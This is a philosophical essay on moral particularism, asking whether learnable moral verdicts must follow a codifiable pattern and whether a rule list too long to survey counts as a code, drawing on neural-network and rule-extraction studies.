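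## Must moral judgment follow a pattern if people can learn it?

Asking people for counterexamples works only because they can judge cases they have never encountered. They learned to do this from a limited number of acts that others praised or blamed. Some philosophers think this ability alone proves that moral verdicts follow a pattern, whether or not anyone ever extracts it.

### The argument from learning

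Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how descriptive information can change a verdict. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. When we learn that breaking it saved a life, we judge it right. When we then learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept such reversals and, as Cullity and Holton (2002) note in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, are prepared to accept that the same consideration can count for one act and against another. They object to the further claim that no pattern links the descriptions to the verdicts.

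Shapelessness is the claim that the acts a moral word correctly applies to have nothing in common that can be stated in nonmoral terms. On this view, wrongful killings, lies and thefts share only their wrongness. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why particularists who accept the uncodifiability thesis are also committed to shapelessness. If all wrong acts reduced happiness, for example, and no other acts did, "acts that reduce happiness are wrong" would be a code.

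According to the argument against shapelessness, people learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and can then tell whether a new act is right. If right acts had nothing in common in nonmoral terms, those examples would give no guidance about new acts. So right acts must share a nonmoral pattern, which learners have picked up even if they can't put it into words.

The pattern need not be a single feature. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Catch and tennis both use a ball, tennis and Scrabble both have a score, and Scrabble and chess both use a board. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would answer that all four have a ball, a score or a board. Tsu concedes that this is more informative than saying that each is catch, tennis, Scrabble or chess, which is trivially true. The list of features also covers draughts, which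 is not one of the four games. But it covers school exams too, since they have scores, and nobody has yet produced a list that fits all games and nothing else.

### What successful prediction proves

Part of the argument is sound. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe each act, which gives 1,024 possible descriptions, and a learner has seen the verdicts on 100 of them. If a separate coin toss had settled each verdict, the learner could only guess at the other 924, and the chance of getting at least 90 out of 100 unseen verdicts right would be about one in 65 quadrillion. Anyone who predicts new verdicts that well has found some regularity in how the verdicts depend on the facts.

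The regularity can have exceptions, though. Suppose one fact settles 90% of verdicts and coin tosses settle the rest. Someone who has learned the fact will be right about 95% of the time, although no rule covers the remaining cases. To prove that the pattern has no exceptions, we would have to assume that competent judges never go wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, McKeever and Ridge, who defend principles, argue that a particular piece of moral knowledge presupposes only default principles, which hold other things being equal. They think exceptionless principles are needed only for practical wisdom, which they define as including reliable judgment in a full range of new circumstances. Critics reply that nobody may be that wise, and that a wide-ranging skill can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. The argument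 from learning therefore depends on how reliably people judge cases unlike any they have met.

### Learning without a common feature

Tsu collects several accounts of how people could learn a word whose instances have no feature in common. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch held that people learn the features of typical examples. They identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which is hard to explain if they check both for the same feature. The philosopher John Horty describes competence as knowing defaults, such as "birds fly", and knowing what defeats them. When we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it flies, and we withdraw the inference when we hear that it is a penguin.

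*Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". Speakers understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although "and" does not simply join two statements in any of them. An experienced moral judge may likewise know a range of differences cruelty can make, with no core they all share.

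These accounts weaken the case for a common feature much more than the case for a code. A program with a finite set of instructions can store typical examples, measure how similar a new case is to them and apply a cut-off. A long dictionary entry can list the uses of "and". Defaults are also compatible with a code if the list of defeaters is finite. If it isn't, learners must be able to recognise defeaters they have never met, and we still have to explain how they do it.

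People can learn patterns they can't state, which weakens another reply, that a common pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it and that someone would then surely have written it down. Most of us recognise a friend's face instantly but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

### Jade, grue and the choice of a similarity measure

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how the things are. They point out that we expect people who defend abortion to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who call contraception unnatural to explain why they don't object to glasses. They argue that if right acts shared no pattern in nonmoral terms, it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" so consistently to them and to nothing else.

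Tsu asks what "consistently" means here. If it means following a rule, a rule can group very different things together. The invented word "grue" applies to things that look green if examined today or earlier and to things that look blue if examined later. Jade is a more realistic example. People use the name only for jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry.

Both examples support Tsu's point that consistent use does not require a common nature, but both words have very short codes. "Jadeite or nephrite" has only two parts. Tsu dismisses such a description as trivial, like saying that two wrong acts share the property of being either stealing or killing. But a gemologist can apply "jadeite or nephrite" to any number of new stones, which would be impossible with a list of individual stones. If wrong acts fell into ten unrelated kinds, each with its own nonmoral description,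 morality would be shapeless in Tsu's sense and still have a code with ten rules.

Tsu also divides the supposed platitude into two claims: unless there is a good reason otherwise, similar things should get the same word, and dissimilar things should get different words. Shapelessness could conflict only with the second claim, and he suggests that a shared way of life may provide the good reason. He adds that both claims are empty until someone chooses a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are alike on some measures and very different on others.

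That last point is a good reply to the charge that shapelessness makes moral language arbitrary, but it is compatible with a code. If right acts lie close together on some measure that anyone can calculate from nonmoral facts, that measure and a cut-off would be enough to identify them. To defend uncodifiability, particularists have to say that no such measure exists, or that only someone who already judges well could apply it.

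### A pattern that only insiders can see

McDowell takes the second option. As Tsu presents his account, right acts belong together because the people who judge them share interests, feelings and a sense of which things are alike. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they have in common, but not understand why anyone calls them pious.

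If the foreigner can predict from descriptions alone which other acts the locals will call pious, the acts have a nonmoral pattern, even if he doesn't understand its point. A network trained only on nonmoral descriptions is in the same position. As Tsu notes, McDowell claims only that outsiders may have no way to master the word and apply it to new cases. One successful network wouldn't refute that claim, but it would show that outsiders can do this for the acts tested. A language model is a less clean test because it has read a great deal of what insiders write.

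A related reply is that the pattern exists but only moral words can express it. Cullity and Holton discuss the claim that enjoyment is a reason to act. Sadistic enjoyment seems to be an exception, as do enjoying the sight of harm without malice and enjoying destruction that hurts nobody. The only succinct way to exclude all three may be to say that innocuous enjoyment is a reason. Roger Crisp, whom they cite, treats lying similarly. Lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, so "dishonesty counts against an act" can hold in every case even though no equally simple rule about lying does.

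But people also have to learn the word "dishonest", so the argument from learning applies to it too. If dishonest acts share a nonmoral pattern, we can replace the word in the rule with that pattern. If they don't, we still need to know how people learned the word. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who think such words have no separable descriptive part must accept that these words are shapeless too.

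*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* distinguishes a weaker and a stronger shapelessness thesis. The weaker thesis is that no nonmoral pattern is part of what a word such as "cruel" means. Someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover such a pattern, just as chemists discovered what jade is made of. The stronger thesis is that there is no pattern to discover, and reflecting on concepts can't establish that none exists. Cullity and Holton similarly find it hard to see how anyone could show that no possible descriptive concept matches a moral one, rather than that we have no such concept now. Rule extraction bears on the stronger thesis, especially when a program can invent new features.

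### Shapeless but simple

Even extreme shapelessness would not prove that there is no code. Oddie, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, built a small model of value to show this. In the model, value is radically holistic and extremely shapeless, yet it follows principles that are codifiable on any plausible understanding of the term.

Right acts can look patternless even though a one-line rule describes them. Under the parity rule, for example, an act is right if an odd number of ten conditions hold. Each condition counts in favour of the act in half of all contexts and against it in the other half. Each also holds in exactly half of the right acts and half of the wrong ones.

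A child would have almost no chance of learning this rule from examples. People do learn moral words, so we have good evidence against this kind of shapelessness, but that evidence works by ruling out a code. Oddie thinks we could in principle settle whether the actual structure of value is codifiable, but that doing so in practice would be extraordinarily difficult.

### When a network is a compression

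Trained networks let us test the argument from learning without relying on people's reports of their own competence. The network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the Moral Machine has about 3,500 weights, while the data contain 15.2 million decisions, which take one bit each to list. At 32 bits each, the weights take about 112,000 bits, and if the network is right on 76.8% of the decisions, listing its errors takes another 11.9 million. Using the network therefore shortens the list by about 3.3 million bits, roughly thirty times the length of the weights. Random decisions would almost never allow such a reduction.

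This refutes the view that nonmoral facts give no guidance about people's verdicts. Few particularists hold that view, since many accept general truths such as "pain is bad" as long as these can have exceptions. The remaining 11.9 million bits include disagreements between players, slips and possibly exceptions that follow no rule, but we can't tell from the total how much each contributes.

The acts the network calls wrong must have a nonmoral pattern, because its weights specify which acts those are. But the same would be true of a network that judged badly, so this doesn't count against shapelessness. Shapelessness is a claim about the acts that people call wrong, or the acts that really are wrong.

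A better test is to examine the cases where simple rules fail. Suppose a short rule set agrees with people on 90 of 100 unseen cases, and a network agrees with them on 97. The network must then be right on at least seven of the ten cases that the rules get wrong. If the rules are good enough to settle the ordinary cases, the network is very unlikely to have done that by luck, so most of those exceptions would have a pattern of their own. If the network did no better than guessing on the ten, the result would be consistent with shapelessness, but also with careless labels or too little training data.

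### Guarini's network

The first networks in this debate were much smaller. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) argued that learning from examples does not require similarities that only a generalist can accept, and he looked to neural networks for support. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini questioned whether Dancy's particularism could explain why some cases seem more alike than others. Guarini's 2013 network, trained on stories of killing and letting die, let him examine similarity directly.

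That network read each story one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copied the values of its 24 hidden units into 24 memory units, which fed them back in with the next phrase. Guarini found that it learned much faster if he trained it to classify each story as it came in rather than only at the end. Of the 59 training stories, four described one person killing the other to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and four described one person letting the other die for the same reason. The network classified all 33 new stories of killing for freedom as impermissible and all 33 new stories of letting die for freedom as permissible.

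The network had learned something that extended to new stories, but what it had learned was not a compression, because it has about 800 weights and there were only 326 stories in all. The new stories also recombined phrases from the old ones. A rule with two conditions covers all 66 stories about freedom.

Guarini then examined the hidden units. Their 24 values for each finished story give it a position in a 24-dimensional space. He had given the network no information about which stories were alike, yet permissible and impermissible stories separated neatly along the direction in which the positions varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents moved a story towards one end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the other. The more such features a story had, the further it moved.

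The network classified stories of killing for freedom as impermissible, but one that he examined lay closer to the permissible stories, on a measure of distance that allows for how spread out a group is. He inferred that freedom outweighed killing in the hidden layer and that killing outweighed freedom at the output. On this reading, each feature keeps its direction while its weight changes, so the network follows weak contributory standards. He argued that if killing for freedom counted as an indivisible whole, it would be a mystery why its parts affected the story's position in such a regular way.

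He also gave a general argument against extreme holism, the view that features have no tendencies outside a context. A learner who knew only how features behaved in particular past cases would be a "massive lookup table", unable to say anything about a new combination of features.

This goes too far. In our earlier chatbot example, refusing is a merit if the question is dangerous and a fault if it is harmless. Refusing counts neither for nor against a response on its own, but someone who has learned how its value depends on the danger can apply the lesson to any number of new questions. Guarini's argument works only if a feature's role depends on nearly everything else in the case. His network is also weak evidence about which kind of holism fits morality, because he supplied the stories and the training. If each feature always counted in the same direction in the training verdicts, the network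 had no reversal to learn.

### Testing the rules on a new kind of case

Guarini also described a problem that his network could not have solved. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewy" share no morally relevant phrase, but someone with the concept of autonomy sees that both acts violate it. A network trained without that concept could not interpret a description that mentioned it. We therefore need test cases of a new kind, not just new mixtures of familiar features, to learn whether people's verdicts share a pattern.

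For example, a researcher could train a network on verdicts about promises, thefts and lies, extract rules from it using the same cases, then test both on breaches of confidence. The researcher would also need to compare both with people's verdicts, because fidelity doesn't measure mistakes that the rules share with the network. The invented figures below show how often each would agree with the majority on breaches of confidence. Giving the same answer every time would score 60%.

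| What is true of people's verdicts | Network given nonmoral facts | 20 rules in nonmoral terms | 20 rules that may use moral words | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short nonmoral pattern covers every kind | 87% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| A long nonmoral pattern covers every kind | 87% | 64% | 64% to 85% | 90% |
| Only moral words can express the pattern | 62% | 62% | 85% | 90% |
| Each kind needs rules of its own | 62% | 61% | 63% | 90% |
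| People's skill does not extend to the new kind | 62% | 61% | 63% | 64% |

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument predicts one of the first two rows, but not which one, because it allows for an enormously complicated pattern. Whether a pattern that nobody can read counts as a code is a separate question. McDowell's view fits the third and fourth rows best. The last row would fit a modest view of moral skill, but it would also remove the evidence for a pattern, since people would have no competence on the new kind for a pattern to explain.

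The curves should differ in shape as well. If a short pattern covers every kind, fidelity on old and new kinds should rise together and level off at about the same rule count. If the rules only summarise past verdicts, fidelity on the old kinds will keep rising while fidelity on the new kind stays near 60%. Fidelity on the new kind may also fall, because rules fitted to details of promises and thefts can give the wrong verdict on confidences.

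A good score for rules that use moral words such as "disloyal" needs careful interpretation, because whoever applies the rules may decide that an act is disloyal by first deciding that it is wrong. The rules would then show how moral words relate to one another, but not how any of them depends on nonmoral facts.

A poor score may mean only that the earlier cases lacked a feature, such as whether someone spoke in confidence. The researcher can add that feature, provide fifty verdicts on the new kind of case and count the extra rules needed to restore the earlier level of agreement. Five kinds of case might take about 100 rules if each kind needs its own, but only about 30 if they share a pattern, with 20 for the first kind and two or three more for each of the others.

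In the closest existing result, Findeis and colleagues could not transfer principles between choices about helpfulness and choices about harmlessness. But the annotators had received different instructions for the two sets, so this result is weak evidence on whether one person's moral judgments share a pattern.

A single new kind is a small sample. Even if a researcher chose ten new kinds at random and the rules succeeded on all ten, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rules would fail on fewer than about 26% of kinds.

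## Does a code too long for anyone to survey count as a code?

Suppose a researcher had a list of thousands of rules that matched people's verdicts even on new kinds of case. Philosophers could disagree about whether the list refuted the uncodifiability thesis, because "codify" can mean several things. Furlan describes the thesis as the claim that there is no way to "finitely or reasonably" detail the exceptions to moral principles. The list would be finite, but few people would call it reasonable.

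### Demands on a code

By definition, a codification is finite and gives a verdict on each case from a description of that case. One might also require it to be shorter than a list of the cases it covers and to use only descriptive terms. Other possible requirements are that people can learn the code, use it in real time and check it as a whole.

NN2Rules extracted 12,802 rules from a network that predicts incomes. They are a convenient example because anyone can understand each rule. The table compares them with a list of all 108,864 possible descriptions and with the philosopher W. D. Ross's six duties, which include keeping promises, being just and not harming others.

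| Demand | Ross's six duties | 12,802 rules | One row per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | yes | yes | yes |
| Yields verdicts without further judgment | no | yes | yes |
| Shorter than the cases it covers | yes | depends on the cases | no |
| Uses only descriptive terms | no | yes | yes |
| A person could learn it | yes | hardly | no |
| A person could use it in real time | only with judgment | with an index | with an index |
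| A person could check it as a whole | yes | no | no |

Ross's duties are easy to learn, but they can conflict. As Furlan explains, someone who has promised to be in one place and is needed in another must judge which duty carries more weight. The 12,802 rules require no such judgment, but there are too many for anyone to keep in mind.

The third row depends on which cases are counted. The rules take up about an eighth as many lines as the full list of descriptions, but about seven times as many as the distinct descriptions labelled positive in the training data.

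A long list can be much easier to use than to check. NN2Rules puts the features in a fixed order, so someone could sort the rules like dictionary entries and find the applicable rule in at most nine steps, one for each fact about the person. Checking every rule at a minute each would take about 213 hours, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of the early rules.

Another difficulty is learning a code from examples. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), 40 people in one experiment and 220 in another had to work out abstract rules, and their success depended strongly on how complex the rule was. People who got a problem wrong often gave the same wrong answer, so a community could share a mistaken version of a complicated code without noticing.

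### A proof that nobody could read in full

Mathematicians have faced a similar question about proofs. Wittgenstein wrote that "a mathematical proof must be perspicuous". As Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, he required that people be able to reproduce a proof easily and be certain they have reproduced the same one. Philosophers call this property surveyability.

The proof of the four-colour theorem challenged the requirement. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the infinitely many possible maps to more than a thousand cases and having a computer check them. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the check took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

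In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the new proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Traditional proofs were convincing and surveyable, and they could be translated into formal logic. This one was not surveyable, because no one could check the computer's calculations by hand in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to rely on evidence that the machine worked properly, so Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly from experience, as scientists know the result of an experiment.

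Secco and Pereira describe several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. If I can't follow a good mathematician's argument, it doesn't become a proof in a different sense, and the same holds if nobody can follow a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also rest on a belief that nobody made a mistake. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge gained from a computer proof is partly empirical, but noted that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

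The theorem's history supports Prawitz. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that needed only four cases and was short enough to survey, yet Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* that it took ten years for anyone to realise it was wrong. The later proof, which is too long to survey, has held up.

If we can know a theorem without anyone grasping every step of its proof, we can know that a long code exists in the same way. Secco and Pereira use O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough. They argue that the four-colour proof is globally surveyable because people can understand the algorithms the computer ran. Similarly, someone who understands how NN2Rules combines conditions can see why its list of rules must match the network without reading any of them.

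### Where the comparison with proof breaks down

This shows the reader only that the list is faithful to the network. In the four-colour proof, the computer tested each case for exactly the property that the theorem needed, but no extraction method tests whether a moral rule is right. If the network learned a prejudice from its training data, a perfect extraction would reproduce it, perhaps in a rule so far down the list that nobody would read it.

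People also use proofs and codes differently. Once mathematicians have checked a proof, they can rely on the theorem, which fits in a sentence, without rereading the proof. A moral code has no such short conclusion, so anyone who wants guidance must consult the whole code for every decision.

Checking a sample is more useful for a long code than for a long proof, because a bad rule affects only the cases it covers, while a single bad case can destroy a proof. If careful reviewers approved all 300 rules in a random sample, we could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 1% of the rules were bad. Up to about 128 of the 12,802 rules could still be bad, and those might be the most important ones.

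A moral code must also justify its verdicts to the people they affect. A single rule from a long list can partly do this, for example by stating that breaking a promise is wrong when nobody was in danger and the promise wasn't forced. But if the code excuses breaking a promise made under a threat to one's brother and not one made under a threat to one's friend, anyone who asks why will want a reason that covers both rules. A list that people can read only one rule at a time may not contain such a reason.

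### How people cope with longer and harder rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much harder extra rules make an explanation to use. Their rules described which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, whose unfamiliar tastes and illnesses kept participants from relying on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367, having excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions.

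In the experiments on length, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Accuracy did not clearly decline, possibly because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. If each line still added a second far beyond ten lines, which nobody has tested, someone reading all 12,802 rules for a single case would need about four hours.

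People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept where it was used than when the rules used a name defined elsewhere. Inventing a new term can therefore shorten a code but make it slower to use. People also took longer and made more mistakes when asked whether changing one fact would change the verdict than when asked for the verdict itself. This matters because moral arguments often depend on questions about such changes.

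Even a single rule can be hard to follow. Gill and Qiao (2026), in *Choosing Complexity*, had people type a sequence of 20 letters, responding to letters that a computer chose at random. The rule stayed on the screen throughout. To succeed, they had to get all 20 right within 60 seconds. In pilot sessions, 103 people tried all four of these rules:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type x until an "a" appears, then y for the rest of the round | 98.1% |
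| Type x until an "a" appears, then y until the next "a", then start over | 75.7% |
| Type x until an "a" and later a "b" have appeared, then y until the next "a", then start over | 51.5% |
| The same, but wait for an "a" and then two "b"s | 43.2% |

The standard was strict, since someone who got each letter right 96% of the time would succeed on only about 44% of attempts. Gill and Qiao also chose the time limit so that people would make mistakes. Still, every rule fits in one or two sentences, and about half of these people failed at the last two. In the main experiment, 307 students chose between an easier rule and a harder one that paid more. Gill and Qiao estimate that about a quarter of the choices were wrong, and that in every such case the student picked the harder rule when the easier one would have paid better on average. People may likewise adopt moral rules that are too complicated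 for them to follow reliably.

The tasks came from Oprea's *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (2020), which found that people would pay to avoid following complex rules again. The *Online Appendix for "What Makes a Rule Complex?"* reports that each additional state (a stage of the rule that people must keep track of) raised the amount they would pay by 17 to 26 cents, depending on the analysis. Rules that took longer on average also led to more mistakes. But a rule that people could simplify by counting, such as waiting for three "b"s, was quicker and easier than others with the same number of states. How hard a rule is for people therefore depends on whether they can find a short way to represent it, just as the number of rules in an extraction depends on the rule language.

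Some professions deliberately accept a less accurate code so that people can use it. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits medical checklists to six rules so that staff can memorise them and apply them at the bedside. Longer checklists predicted better on every data set tested.

### Churchland's argument from skill

Churchland regards moral knowledge as a skill and thinks that people who search for moral rules misunderstand it. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules about dribbling, passing and shooting could not recall and apply the right one in time. Churchland thinks any creature that had to find the relevant rules among so many would face the same problem. He adds that chimpanzees punish a youngster for stealing food from an infant, although they have no language in which to state a rule. He also describes a congressman who went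 on television to defend a courthouse display of the Ten Commandments, called them the foundation of morality, and could name only three. Churchland presumes that he was still a decent man.

On Churchland's account, people match each new situation to prototypes, which are typical situations they have learned from experience. A child who sees Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag beside Michael recognises a theft, expects a quarrel and protests, all within a second.

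The argument about time is convincing against the idea that people consciously search a long list of rules. It is weaker against the idea that the rules are built into the brain, because Churchland himself stresses that brain cells work simultaneously. A network could have 10,000 units, each active only when the conditions of one rule hold, and an output unit that responds if any of them is active. The network would check all 10,000 rules in two steps.

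Churchland's discussion of chess shows how a code can exist without being usable by people. A program that looks four rounds of moves ahead must consider almost a trillion sequences. Churchland says that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 only because computers are, by his estimate, about a trillion times faster than brains. That dependence on speed is good evidence that people do not play chess this way. But the program that won was a finite set of explicit instructions.

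*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measured how often people can state a pattern that they follow. Participants tried to predict the decisions of an AI system whose rule the researchers knew. In the two groups with enough data to examine, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly. Only 12 could state the rule, while nine gave a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have been using a rule that was wrong but close enough to score 80%. Even so, if skilled judges can't state a code, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

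Churchland's argument about recognition holds up better. To apply a rule against theft, people first have to recognise an act as theft, and Johnny may have been taking back his own banana. Churchland thinks that moral disputes are usually about recognition. Both sides of the abortion debate can accept that innocent people have a right to live, yet disagree about whether a fetus is a person. A code written in descriptive terms would have to include whatever people use to classify such cases, which could make it enormous. From the number of connections in a brain, Churchland estimates that a person could learn at most 1.5 billion prototypes, though he doubts that anyone has that many. At 60 bits each, they would fit in about 11 gigabytes, but reading them at one per second would take more than 47 years. His account is therefore compatible with a code that is finite but far too long to survey.

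### Existence and guidance

If morality is codifiable whenever some finite set of rules gives the right verdict on every case, a code too long to read would refute the uncodifiability thesis. McDowell ruled out any universal formula, and a formula with a billion clauses is still a formula. We already accept that a code can be too long for one person to master, since we consider a country's tax law codified however long its tax code is. Each rule in such a list also states which facts decide a case, unlike a network's weights.

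But McDowell also denied that a virtuous person works by deduction from a known principle, and nobody can know a list that is too long to learn. If a code must be something a person can follow without further judgment, the long list does not refute the thesis. Someone could memorise the six rules that settle the most cases, as clinicians do with a checklist, but they would then need judgment to recognise cases those rules don't cover.

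Both conclusions can be true. If such a list existed, philosophers would be wrong to say that morality is uncodifiable because there is nothing to write down, but they would still be right to say that no code can replace good judgment in a human life.

There is no exact length at which a code becomes too long to guide people, because some decisions allow more time than others. Reading sixty rules at one per second would take a minute, which is acceptable for someone deciding whether to report a colleague but too slow for a driver deciding whether to swerve.

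### A machine that can read the whole list

A computer program could find the right rule among 12,802 and display it almost instantly. This would meet the requirement of real-time use, as long as someone had already described the case in the terms the rules use. If a language model produced that description from a written story, the description would depend partly on the model's own judgment.

Language models are less dependable when they have to follow many rules at once. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about the form of an answer, such as its length and which words to include. At 80 rules, no model produced a single answer that followed them all. But even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of answers. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, a small older model,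 could apply about 37 or 38 word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy. These limits matter little, though, for a moral code whose rules each settle different cases, because an ordinary program can pick out the rule that applies.

A program could also do some of the checking. The 108,864 descriptions form about 1.7 million pairs that differ in only one fact, and the program could list every pair with opposite verdicts. For a moral code, it could check that no rule excuses killing for money, provided someone had defined killing for money in descriptive terms. People could then survey a short list of properties that the code is certain to have. They would still have to decide which properties to check, and the list of opposite verdicts might be too long to read.

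If we allow people to use tools, this affects whether the code can guide them, but not whether it exists. "Do what the program recommends" is easy to learn, and it is more informative than "do what a kind person would do", because the program can show the rule behind each verdict. But if McDowell is right, the program's verdict will eventually seem wrong in some case. People who then overrule it are relying on their own judgment again, and those who never overrule it will repeat any mistakes in the code.
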